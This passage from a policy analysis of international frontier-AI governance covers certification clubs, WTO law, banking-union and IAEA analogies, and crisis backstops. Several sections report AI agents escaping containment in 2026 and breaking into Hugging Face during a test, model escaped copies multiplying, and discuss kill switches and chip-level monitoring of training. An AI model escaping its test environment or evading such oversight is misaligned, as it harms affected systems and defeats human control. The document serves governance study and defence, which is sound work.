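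Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the San Francisco Declaration the following week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Anews. By 4 December, no report had appeared that they or anyone else had signed it. In June, the Commission had signed a different text for the EU, Pax Silica's founding declaration (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

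According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), participants have discussed what the working groups could deliver within six months. The declaration does not specify how governments will carry out their commitments, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes. The State Department has separately proposed spending up to $50 million on a system to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama. Such a system might help a certification club track chips, and Pax Silica already includes important suppliers such as Japan and South Korea. But the United States would first have to want safety audits, including audits of its own rules.

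### Trade law and disguised protectionism

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from treating imports worse because of their country of origin. Trager and colleagues point to exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health and for essential security interests. A country using the health exception must not discriminate arbitrarily or use health as a pretext for restricting trade. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers also relies heavily on international standards, which the IAIO would provide.

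A dispute about shrimp shows how such a case might go. The United States barred shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it excluded shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if they came from uncertified countries. The United States then agreed to accept foreign programmes that differed from its own but were comparably effective, and the revised ban survived a challenge in 2001.

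An AI scheme could have the same problem, because it would bar a careful developer whose government had failed an audit. Members could let such a developer sell to them if it passed equivalent checks. That would be fairer and easier to defend, but would put less pressure on the government to improve. An excluded country might win a WTO case and still gain little, because the WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

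Members might also write standards that their own companies already meet and their competitors cannot, such as a shutdown rule that keeps out open-weight developers. Trager and colleagues would give seats on the IAIO's board to countries with and without frontier developers, technical experts and civil society. A common audit would also leave less room for favouritism than separate national bans, provided members followed its results. The FAA's separate assessments suggest that the most powerful members might insist on judging for themselves.

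### Rival blocs

Trade restrictions could split the world into competing groups. VOA reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. China has its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has grown from 29 to 37 members since July, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. The same article cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. China could respond to a club's chip restrictions by withholding minerals that the club's chipmakers need.

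Supporters can answer that a certification club, unlike a military alliance, would be open to any country that passed the audit. The FATF began with 16 members, and China joined in 2007. The present blocs also overlap: Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Singapore wants its AI systems to work with both American and Chinese ones. But openness reassures outsiders only if they trust the auditors. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* argues that by joining Pax Silica the EU has accepted a place on the United States' technological periphery. A certification club led by the United States would attract the same criticism.

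### Poorer countries

A country could fail an audit because it could not afford a regulator, even if nobody there was building a dangerous model. It might then lose access to chips and AI services that its hospitals and schools need. The standards could reduce this risk by requiring less of countries with little to supervise. A country with no frontier developer and no large data centre would have nothing to license under the scheme that Trager and colleagues sketch, though it would still need officials who could notice if that changed.

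Other countries could also help a country pass certification. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Trager and colleagues would also let the IAIO monitor AI companies for any government that asked. In the joining example, the poorer country would gain by joining if this service cut its cost from 15 to 5. IAIO staff would inspect companies directly, but the country's own government would still have to impose any penalty.

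## Giving supervisory power to an international body

Under jurisdictional certification, an international body judges governments, and each government supervises its own companies. Some proposals would instead let the international body deal with AI developers directly. These proposals differ in how much power governments would hand over.

Suppose a developer is testing an agent that might escape from its test environment. Someone has to set the rules for isolating it, and someone has to inspect the site or its records to check that the developer follows them. If the isolation has a weakness, an official needs the power to order changes, and to stop the model if the developer refuses. If the agent escapes anyway and damages a hospital's computers abroad, someone has to pay for the damage.

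Governments can pool any of these five powers by exercising it through a common body, while keeping the others. For instance, an international fund compensates victims of oil spills from tankers, using money from companies that receive oil by sea, but it has no power to stop a ship.

### What Europe's banking union pools

The banking union is the closest existing case of pooled supervision. Euro area leaders agreed to create it in June 2012, when Spanish banks were in trouble, and the European Central Bank (ECB) began supervising banks in November 2014. It directly oversees more than 100 of the largest, generally those with assets above €30 billion, and can take over supervision of a smaller bank if necessary. Its teams include staff from national supervisors. The ECB can inspect a bank, make it hold more capital, remove its managers and withdraw its licence. Each participating country, whatever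 its size, has one vote on the board that prepares these decisions. The ECB has less power over the rules, which come mainly from EU legislation.

A separate body, the Single Resolution Board, manages resolution, which means winding down or transferring a failing bank in an orderly way. On 6 June 2017 the ECB declared that Spain's Banco Popular was failing, and by the next morning the board had sold it to Santander for one euro. Shareholders and some bondholders took the losses. The sale went much more smoothly than the rescue of Fortis, but it was also an easier case because both banks were Spanish and no government had to contribute money.

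Later that month the ECB declared two banks in Italy's Veneto region to be failing. The board decided that European resolution was not in the public interest, so Italy wound them down under its own law. The ECB had supervised the banks, but Italian taxpayers covered much of the cost. The Italian government provided about €4.8 billion in cash and up to €12 billion in guarantees.

Funding for bank failures is only partly European. Banks have built up a common resolution fund of €80 billion, but each country's own scheme still guarantees deposits. *From achievements to next steps* (Ettl, 2026), an article by an Austrian bank supervisor in the EUROFI Magazine, describes the planned European deposit insurance scheme as the banking union's missing third pillar, alongside common supervision and resolution.

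### Why host countries still hold money at home

If a foreign bank's subsidiary fails, the host country's deposit insurance scheme may have to repay local savers. Restoy, who chairs the Financial Stability Institute, argues in the same magazine that host authorities ring-fence subsidiaries because of this risk, which will remain until the union is complete.

Baldi, of the French bank Crédit Agricole, cites estimates from the ECB and AFME, a financial industry association, that about €225 billion of capital and €250 billion of liquidity are "trapped" in subsidiaries. Supervisors could release this money by waiving some local requirements. Crédit Agricole would benefit from such waivers, but the money also protects local savers.

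A simple example shows why a host country refuses to let a bank move cash out of a subsidiary. Suppose the move would produce gains of €50 million a year across Europe, including €5 million for the host country. It would also create a 1% yearly chance of a €4 billion loss for the host's deposit insurer, an expected loss of €40 million a year. Europe as a whole would benefit, but the host's expected loss would be far larger than its €5 million gain. If a common scheme paid for the losses and the host covered only 5% of them, its expected cost would fall to €2 million a year and it would agree.

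The host might then agree too easily. Paying only 5% of the bill, it would accept any expected loss below €100 million, even though the total gain is only €50 million. Schoenmaker recommends joint supervision alongside shared costs because of this moral hazard.

An international AI body could face similar resistance. If it could inspect developers but not compensate victims, host states would have good reason to keep their own testing institutes and their power to ban a model. The comparison with bank supervision is limited because a host state cannot protect itself from a dangerous model by holding cash. Europe also had a court, a parliament and a common currency before it pooled bank supervision, and there are no global equivalents.

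### An atomic energy agency for AI

Advocates of an AI agency most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, which inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Belfield (2024) proposes a similar International AI Agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It would develop safety standards and monitor compliance, but also help countries share in the benefits of AI. Unlike a certification body, it would monitor companies and data centres itself, though Belfield regards the difference as a matter of degree.

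The agency would grow in stages. National institutes would test models and share their methods, and governments would agree on common safeguards. The agency would then check compliance, at first by comparing what companies publish with what they had promised. Later it would monitor data centres remotely and try out inspections. The network of testing institutes has partly completed the early stages. But Belfield assumed that home states would have regulations for the agency to harmonise, and President Trump revoked the American reporting requirements four months after the paper appeared.

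Critics object that inspectors can count nuclear material but not software. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes scarce chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity. The supply chain for AI chips is also more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods. Each nuclear good under joint export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield acknowledges that this reply would be weaker if developers learned to train models with much less computing power or to spread the work over many small sites.

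One proposed method of remote monitoring sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. If such a run used 5% of the chips in a data centre, challenging 60 chips would give a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them. The auditor would learn only that the chip was busy, and would have to check whether the company had declared other work that explained it. The method also works only for chips that the agency knows about.

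The IAEA has much less power than its reputation suggests. Its inspectors can report a violation to its board, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot shut down a reactor. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, accept some inspections voluntarily. An AI agency modelled closely on the IAEA would therefore exempt the two countries where most frontier developers are based.

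Belfield would add pressure on governments through a separate agreement barring countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. But only national regulators could order a developer to change or stop a model.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a better precedent for inspecting powerful countries, because it monitored the destruction of American and Russian stockpiles. Its treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member country, but no government did so in the treaty's first 28 years.

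### The leaders' call and the scientists' letter

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. By the end of October, more than 30 had endorsed it, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026).

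The call is for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. UN members are asked to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

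The call compels nobody to act. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call creates no agency and leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds. Even the institution the call describes would only convene governments after a model crossed a threshold, and the developer could keep working while they decided what to do.

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a narrower proposal. They want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can hack and to keep a registry, eventually public, of serious security incidents. They also want developers to keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks at first, with independent oversight, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*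 (2026).

Their proposal fits the incidents of 2026 better than monitoring of large training runs would. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, an inspector looking for undeclared training would have found nothing wrong, but a disconnected network would have contained the agents. However, a disconnected agent cannot do research on the internet. The scientists argue that voluntary commitments are not enough, but Report's account mentions no power for the proposed body to punish a developer or stop a test.

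### Bodies that could stop a training run

Other proposals would give an international body the authority to halt development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of their developers' security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

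That power depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. One researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss would look for evidence strong enough to convince politicians that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Others would require developers to show that their model is safe. Current tests often cannot establish either, in which case the institutes would have to allow the model under the first rule and block it under the second.

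The threshold is also difficult to set. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds for regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figure, so all of these thresholds would have covered it. One proposal would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 needed. A treaty with fixed thresholds could soon cover far more models than its inspectors could check.

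*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) goes much further than a power to pause individual models. It proposes a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, under which an international body would monitor developers, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research.

| Body | Set rules | Inspect | Order changes | Stop a bank or model | Pay for the consequences |
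|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European banking union | Mainly through EU legislation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Belfield's agency | Yes | Yes, in stages | Left to national regulators | Left to national regulators | Not a stated role |
| Institution in the leaders' call | Yes | It would "enable verification" | Not a stated role | It would only convene governments | Not a stated role |
| Body in the scientists' letter | Yes, on containment | It would keep an incident registry | Not a stated role | Not a stated role | Not a stated role |
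| Scholefield and colleagues' network | The treaty would set them | Yes | Through required audits | Yes, by pausing development | Not a stated role |
| Scher's body | The treaty would set them | Yes | Yes, by restricting research | Yes, by enforcing a ban | Not a stated role |

None of the AI proposals makes paying for damage a main task of the new body. A hospital that suffered damage would still have to seek compensation from the developer, probably in a foreign court, or from its own government.

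### What governments have said

In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Trump prefers the voluntary White House Accord, which he said has "a tremendous self-policing aspect". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the accord lists what companies "should" do, wording that government lawyers would not leave in an enforceable agreement.

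Some American developers are more open to the idea than their government. In June, OpenAI backed an international organisation that could enable coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. OpenAI would have to give up some freedom under such a body, but so would its competitors.

China has supported the general idea for longer. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 supported UN discussions on establishing "an international institution to govern AI", but also stressed respect for national sovereignty. But China did not sign the leaders' call, and has since founded its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China can easily support an institution in principle while the United States is certain to block it, so its statements are weak evidence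 of whether it would admit inspectors.

Britain and France were also not among the call's first signatories. Britain has focused on its plan for common standards through the G20. According to Belfield, a French national commission had earlier recommended a World AI Organization with binding standards. But the Paris Declaration, from a meeting France hosted in November, created no such organisation.

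Most of the governments behind the call have no leading AI developer of their own. They declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They also asked that countries in every region get access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which matters more to Kenya than to the United States. India, despite its size and large AI market, did not sign. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, endorsed the call, but in October her colleague Henna Virkkunen told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

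### Whether the two main home states could gain

A body without the United States and China could set rules but would have few frontier developers to inspect. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that each country's rational choice is to join the other in holding back frontier development. Just Security published their follow-up, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, in 2026.

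How much power an international body would need depends on what a country gains by racing ahead alone. Suppose two countries each value the outcome at 10 if both hold back, 4 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. If racing alone is worth 8, each country does better by holding back as long as it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A body that could only inspect might be enough, because its reports could raise each country's estimate of that likelihood from, say, 50% to 80%.

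If racing alone is worth 12, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Even if a country fully trusted the other not to race, it would gain 2 by cheating. Inspection therefore helps only if a country suffers for being caught cheating, perhaps because the other country starts racing too or cuts off supplies. If inspectors caught half of all cheating, the penalty would have to be above 4 to deter it.

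War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* makes a similar point about an agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Declaring runs in advance suits both countries if neither expects a small lead to last. If a large lead could become permanent, the country in front would have no reason to join. The case for mutual restraint therefore depends on how long a lead in AI can last, which nobody has established.

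### Secrecy and inspection

The risk that inspectors will pass on a developer's secrets has a precedent in arms control. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they would also have given each side a chance to spy. The treaty that the two countries signed with Britain that year did not ban underground tests.

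War on the Rocks argues that better technology may not settle disputes over how much inspectors can see of AI development. If a government hides more details, inspectors have more doubts, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better analysis of computing records makes cheating easier to detect but also reveals more about the developer's methods.

Negotiators can reduce the problem by asking for less information, such as a declaration that a company is running a large training job, which discloses far less than access to the model. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with both Chinese and Western authors, argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. But a body that learns only the size of a training run cannot judge whether the resulting model is safe, so it would have little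 basis for ordering changes.

### Sovereignty and concentrated power

A country that pools the power to stop a model gives up the final say, which is one of the three goals in the trilemma. Voting rules affect how much control it loses. With one vote per country, as at the ECB, other members could easily outvote the United States. The International Monetary Fund instead gives larger economies more votes and requires an 85% majority for its most important decisions, so the American share of about 16.5% is enough for a veto. A similar rule might persuade the United States to join an AI body, but it would also let the United States block a stop order against an American developer.

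A mistake by an international body could also affect every country it supervises. If three national supervisors each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault, and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single supervisor of the same quality. In practice, national supervisors may use the same tests and make the same mistakes, and a common body could afford better staff. The advantage of having several supervisors is therefore smaller than in this example, but it still gives governments a reason to keep their own testing institutes.

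Power would be most concentrated if an international body were the only one allowed to build the most advanced models. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Its Baruch Plan would have given an international authority control of uranium and dangerous nuclear plants, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* suggests considering a monopoly again because it would need less intrusive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody else was training such models, but the rest of the world would depend on one organisation's judgment and honesty.

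The banking union reduces this danger by dividing its powers. The ECB usually declares that a bank is failing, and the Single Resolution Board decides what to do with it. The European Commission and the member states' ministers then have 24 hours to object, and the bank can go to court afterwards. An AI body could similarly separate inspection from stop orders without adding much delay.

### Whether to build the institution before a crisis

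International negotiations are slow. UN experts began discussing rules for state behaviour in cyberspace in 2004 and agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015. The Indian Express reports that the permanent UN forum that now continues the work still produces nothing binding.

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that speed is only part of the problem. A government may see AI as a copyright or employment issue when talks begin and as a military asset before they end. It will then reopen whatever its officials have agreed. He points out that the EU's AI Act almost failed when AI became politically important partway through the negotiations. He also argues that the United States wants little from other countries on AI, and that the countries that most want a treaty have the least leverage.

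Leicht argues that countries reach agreements when a crisis or a rising cost suddenly aligns their interests. The naval arms race continued after the First World War until Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships, which led to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. He therefore recommends preparing narrow proposals that leaders can take out of "the drawer" at an emergency summit.

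The events of 2026 partly support him. After AI agents escaped that summer, the United States still rejected central control but agreed with China on a channel for reporting incidents, the kind of limited and reactive measure he expects. However, he wrote when most governments were paying little attention to AI. Dozens of leaders have since publicly called for oversight, so governments' views may change less during negotiations.

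His own best example also shows why it helps to have an institution ready. He praises the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme as narrow and effective, but it relied on inspectors from the IAEA, which governments had founded 58 years earlier. Without the agency, the negotiators would have had to recruit and train inspectors in the middle of the dispute.

Europe's banking union followed both legal preparation and a crisis. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 included a clause allowing governments to give the European Central Bank (ECB) supervisory tasks, which they left largely unused for 20 years. When the crisis came, governments could act without negotiating a new treaty. The ECB still took more than two years to begin supervising banks.

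Governments could prepare for AI in a similar way by setting up a small inspectorate now, with access to declared data centres and incident reports. They could also agree in advance on the vote that would let it pause a type of training for, say, 90 days. Leicht could reply that a powerful country might leave when the vote went against it, as the United States left the Iran agreement in 2018. No clause can prevent a withdrawal, but the remaining members would at least have inspectors who already knew what to look for.

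## Managing a crisis without a lender of last resort

An inspectorate set up before an AI crisis could help find out what went wrong, but it could not make emergency loans, which bank authorities often turn to first. A lender of last resort, usually a central bank, makes such loans to solvent firms when no one else will, to stop a panic.

### How an emergency loan stops a run

Even a solvent bank can run out of cash, because it has lent out most of its deposits for years at a time. Suppose a bank has 10 in cash and 90 in loans, and owes its depositors 90, which leaves 10 for its shareholders. A false rumour spreads and depositors withdraw 30. The bank pays 10 from its cash and has to sell loans to raise the other 20. If buyers offer only 60% of what the loans are worth, it must sell loans worth 33.3. It loses 13.3, which is more than the shareholders had, so it becomes insolvent.

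Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, described the standard remedy in his 1873 book *Lombard Street*. In a panic, the central bank should lend freely to sound borrowers, at a high interest rate, against collateral that would be good in normal times. The bank in the example could borrow 20 against loans worth 30. At 8% a year, borrowing for three months would cost it 0.4, and it would not have to sell anything. The high rate discourages banks that could borrow elsewhere, and the collateral protects the central bank if it has misjudged the borrower.

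Bagehot did not want the central bank to save every firm. In 1866 the Bank of England refused to rescue Overend, Gurney and Company, a large, insolvent London finance house, but it lent heavily to other firms when the panic spread.

### Emergency lending across borders

In 2008 many European banks needed dollars to repay short-term debts, and their own central banks could not create dollars. The US Federal Reserve supplied dollars to foreign central banks through swap lines, taking their currencies in exchange. Both sides agreed to reverse the exchange later at the same rate, with interest. Each foreign central bank lent the dollars to its commercial banks and bore the loss if they failed to repay, so the Federal Reserve did not have to judge whether a particular German bank was sound.

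The Federal Reserve opened dollar swap lines to 14 central banks, which owed it about $580 billion at the peak in December 2008 and repaid it in full. No treaty obliged it to lend. It acted partly because the dollar shortage abroad was raising borrowing costs in the United States, and it chose which central banks received lines. Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea got them, but Indonesia asked for one and did not get it.

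In the Credit Suisse rescue of 2023, emergency loans kept the bank open while officials arranged its sale, but they did not restore its clients' trust. On 15 March the Swiss authorities stated that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements and that the Swiss National Bank would lend to it if necessary. Clients kept withdrawing money. Four days later, the government arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion Swiss francs. The central bank's loans reached 168 billion francs, some backed by a government guarantee. The government also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on certain assets.

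### Why firms accept supervision in return

Emergency lending also gives firms a reason to accept supervision. On 21 September 2008, six days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley won approval to become bank holding companies. They accepted closer supervision by the Federal Reserve and gained permanent access to its lending. Until then, they had relied on a temporary programme.

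Most banks comply with their supervisors partly because they may receive emergency support, and partly because they need a licence to take deposits. An American frontier developer has neither reason to comply, because it needs no licence to train a model and would gain no right to emergency support by accepting a supervisor.

### What a backstop would have to supply

A backstop is money, capacity or authority promised in advance for use when ordinary arrangements fail. An AI backstop would need to supply different things in different crises.

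| Crisis | What people would need | Would cash be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Funding crisis: a developer runs out of money | Funds to keep the service and its security going, or a suitable buyer | Often |
| Cut-off: a developer or government switches off a model on which other countries depend | Access to that model or another one, and chips to run it | No |
| Escape: a dangerous model or agent is loose | The means to find it, stop it and repair the damage | No |

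A developer has no depositors, but it can face something like a run if investors refuse new funding and cloud companies demand payment in advance. Suppose it earns €20 billion a year, spends €30 billion and has €5 billion in the bank. It will run out of money in six months, and a €10 billion loan would keep it going for another year. But Bagehot's tests for such a loan, that the borrower is solvent and has good collateral, are hard to apply. The developer's solvency depends on profits from models it has not trained yet, and the chips it could offer as collateral lose value as better ones appear.

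A funding crisis can also become a safety problem. A developer short of money might lay off its security staff while it still holds the weights of a dangerous model. Mehta's proposed safety buffers, which tighten safeguards as capabilities advance, could make trouble less likely, but a developer could not draw on them in a crisis the way a bank draws on its capital.

Emergency cash helps much less when customers lose access to an AI model than it does in a banking crisis. Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in June because Anthropic lacked an export licence, which no loan could have replaced. One hospital can pay a rival supplier, but switching is harder if every customer does it at once. If a supplier that handles 40% of all use stops, the others have to increase their output by two-thirds to replace it, and they may not have the chips. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson,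 Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) considers a worse case, in which the major providers fail simultaneously and disrupt banking, healthcare and food distribution worldwide.

If an AI agent escapes, its developer can shut it down on the developer's own servers but not on someone else's. Recalling a released model is also difficult. If 10,000 people hold copies and a recall reaches 99% of them, 100 copies remain, and any holder can make more. In a bank run, fear causes much of the damage, so a believable promise to lend may be enough to end it. Neither public reassurance nor money makes a dangerous model less capable or brings it back under control, though money can pay for repairs and compensate victims.

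Shutting down a dangerous model that hospitals rely on could cause a second crisis by cutting off their access, so officials may hesitate to do it. A model could become too important to switch off, much as a bank can become too important to close. Arrangements that keep hospitals running without a particular model also make it easier to order that model's shutdown.

No single substitute for a lender of last resort covers all three crises, and several are only inferences from how other industries work.

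| Substitute | Main use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wind-down plans | Funding crisis | Exist for large banks; proposed for AI developers |
| Insurance pools | Compensation after an escape | Exist for nuclear accidents; a pool for frontier developers is an inference |
| Reserved computing capacity | Cut-off | Government priority is a proposal based on American emergency law; a reserve for host states is an inference |
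| Guaranteed access for allies | Cut-off | Inference from swap lines |
| Alternative suppliers | Cut-off | Exist, with limited spare capacity |
| Incident teams | Escape | Exist for ordinary cyberattacks; allied teams for AI are a proposal |
| Emergency notification | Escape | The United States and China have agreed on a channel, with no public sign that it works |

### Wind-down plans and insurance pools

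Large banks have to plan for their own failure, and Mehta would require similar plans from AI developers. A useful plan would name who keeps the service running, who guards the model's parameters and who may buy them. It would also need money that other creditors cannot claim. If running the service costs €10 million a day, giving customers 90 days to move elsewhere would require €900 million.

The choice of buyer matters to other countries. Creditors would usually want the highest price, but the highest bidder might plan to remove the model's safeguards. The home state may be able to block the sale. A host state can do little more than keep the buyer out of its market, so it would want a say in the plan before the developer fails.

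Officials may not follow their crisis plans. Swiss and foreign authorities had spent years preparing for the possible failure of Credit Suisse, but the Swiss government chose a sale to UBS, partly because it feared that using the resolution plan would spread the panic. If an AI developer were failing, officials might be just as tempted by a quick sale to a competitor, although it would leave even fewer companies at the frontier.

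Insurance pools help pay for harm. Under a 1957 American law, every nuclear reactor operator buys private insurance and must also contribute if an accident at anyone's reactor costs more than that insurance covers. Together these provide about $16 billion. More than 90 reactors share the burden. An AI pool might have a dozen members, and each would have to promise about $1.3 billion to reach the same total. The largest developers could probably afford that, but a flaw shared by several models could lead to many claims at once.

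Members of a pool would have good reason to watch each other, since each would pay for the others' accidents. The pool could also charge careless developers more, though the right price would be hard to set. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that insurers need new methods to estimate complex AI risks. It recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses and, for some harms, strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not at fault. For catastrophic risks that no insurer can cover, it would expand punitive damages. The threat of damages may make a developer more careful, but if a catastrophe bankrupts the developer, the victims may collect very little.

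An international pool would also need rules on how foreign victims can claim and which country pays when the pool is empty. EU governments still have not agreed on common deposit insurance, even though they know far more about bank failures than anyone knows about AI accidents.

### Keeping essential services running

The US Defense Production Act has allowed the president to make companies fulfil certain contracts first in the interests of national defence, which the Act defines broadly. The government used this power to obtain masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to LawAI, some people have suggested using it to give the government priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. The Act also included a stronger power to allocate materials and services directly, which the government had not used since the end of the Cold War. LawAI's analysis predates September 2025,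 when the Act was due to expire, so it holds only for powers that Congress has since renewed.

This kind of priority could make a shortage worse abroad. If Washington takes computing capacity for American hospitals, the cloud company may have to take it from a customer in Brazil. Host states would need their own reserve, but it would only have to cover essential services. Suppose a country normally needs 100,000 advanced chips for its AI services, and hospitals, banks and emergency services account for 5% of the use. A reserve of 5,000 chips would cover them. At €40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, the reserve would cost €200 million, plus electricity and staff. The government could rent the chips out in normal times on condition that it could take them back within hours.

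A reserve of chips is useless without a model to run on them. This could be an open-weight model, perhaps less capable than the one it replaced, as long as hospitals had already tested their software with it. Several poorer countries could share a reserve, but they would have to agree in advance on who gets priority if they all need it at once.

Governments could guarantee allies' access to AI models through an arrangement similar to central bank swap lines. The home state could promise that if it restricted a model, essential services in certain countries would keep access for at least 60 days, unless the model itself was too dangerous to run. Each host government would choose the users and answer for their conduct, so American officials, for example, would not have to vet every hospital in Japan. Under the swap lines, foreign central banks similarly chose which banks received dollars and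 bore any losses on those loans.

The promise would be reliable only if the home state had good reasons to keep it. The Federal Reserve helped foreign banks partly to protect American markets. An American administration might see less to lose from cutting off a foreign hospital's access to AI models, though American developers would lose customers who no longer trusted them. Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines have more to offer in return for the promise. According to VOA, the State Department said that Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supplies, aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit that reliance to apply pressure. Members could reasonably ask the United States to accept limits on its own power as a supplier of models.

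Customers can already keep a second AI supplier ready, but the two may depend on the same cloud company or chips. If each has a 1% chance of failing in a given month and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail in the same month is 0.01%. If a shared cause accounts for one-fifth of each supplier's failures, that chance rises to about 0.2%, roughly 20 times as high. A hospital choosing a second supplier should therefore ask what it has in common with the first.

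### Response teams and emergency powers

Countries already have teams that respond to cyberattacks, and the World Health Organization brings together medical experts during outbreaks. Chatham House, the British institute that published the work of Wilkinson and colleagues, proposes similar cross-border teams of AI experts to diagnose a threat and help contain it. It suggests starting with allies that already share intelligence and test models together, and probably basing the teams in the international network of AI safety institutes.

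That choice would make the teams quicker to set up, but China is not in the network. If a Chinese model caused the crisis, an allied team could examine a published copy and help the victims, but it would need China's consent to enter the developer's offices or read its records. If the developer were American, the team would still depend on the company or the US government for access.

Experts also cannot make people install a fix. Microsoft released one in March 2017 for the software flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later. Parts of Britain's National Health Service had not installed it, and hospitals had to cancel appointments. After an AI escape, a team might find the weakness within hours and still spend weeks persuading thousands of organisations to fix it.

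The Chatham House recommendations include giving national authorities emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined in advance. Officials could demand data quickly and temporarily restrict a system, subject to limits set by the courts. Developers would build "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it is about to produce a dangerous answer, and "kill switches", which shut it down or pause it. These tools would be valuable while the developer controls the model, but they would do little against a stolen copy because the thief can remove them.

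Governments could also draft agreements before they need them. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which reduces the use of certain gases that warm the climate. A US-led draft was ready years before governments agreed on it. For AI, the draft would fix the main duties, while other parts could change to suit the crisis. Officials would practise with simulated emergencies. Leicht similarly proposes keeping proposals ready, but Chatham House would add working relationships among the people who have to use them.

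The Kigali Amendment's negotiators had years of measurements of hydrofluorocarbons and knew what could replace them. Negotiators drafting an AI agreement would have to plan for a crisis that may differ greatly from the one they imagine. Predefined conditions for using emergency powers might not be met when officials need those powers, or might be met after a harmless fault. A short list of practical duties, such as preserving records and answering another government's questions within 12 hours, would probably be more useful than a detailed plan for one scenario.

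### The US–China incident channel

An early warning lets other governments act while the problem is still small. Suppose the number of copies of an escaped agent doubles every six hours. If a warning sits unread for 36 hours, about as long as OpenAI's email to Australia did, one copy becomes 64 in that time.

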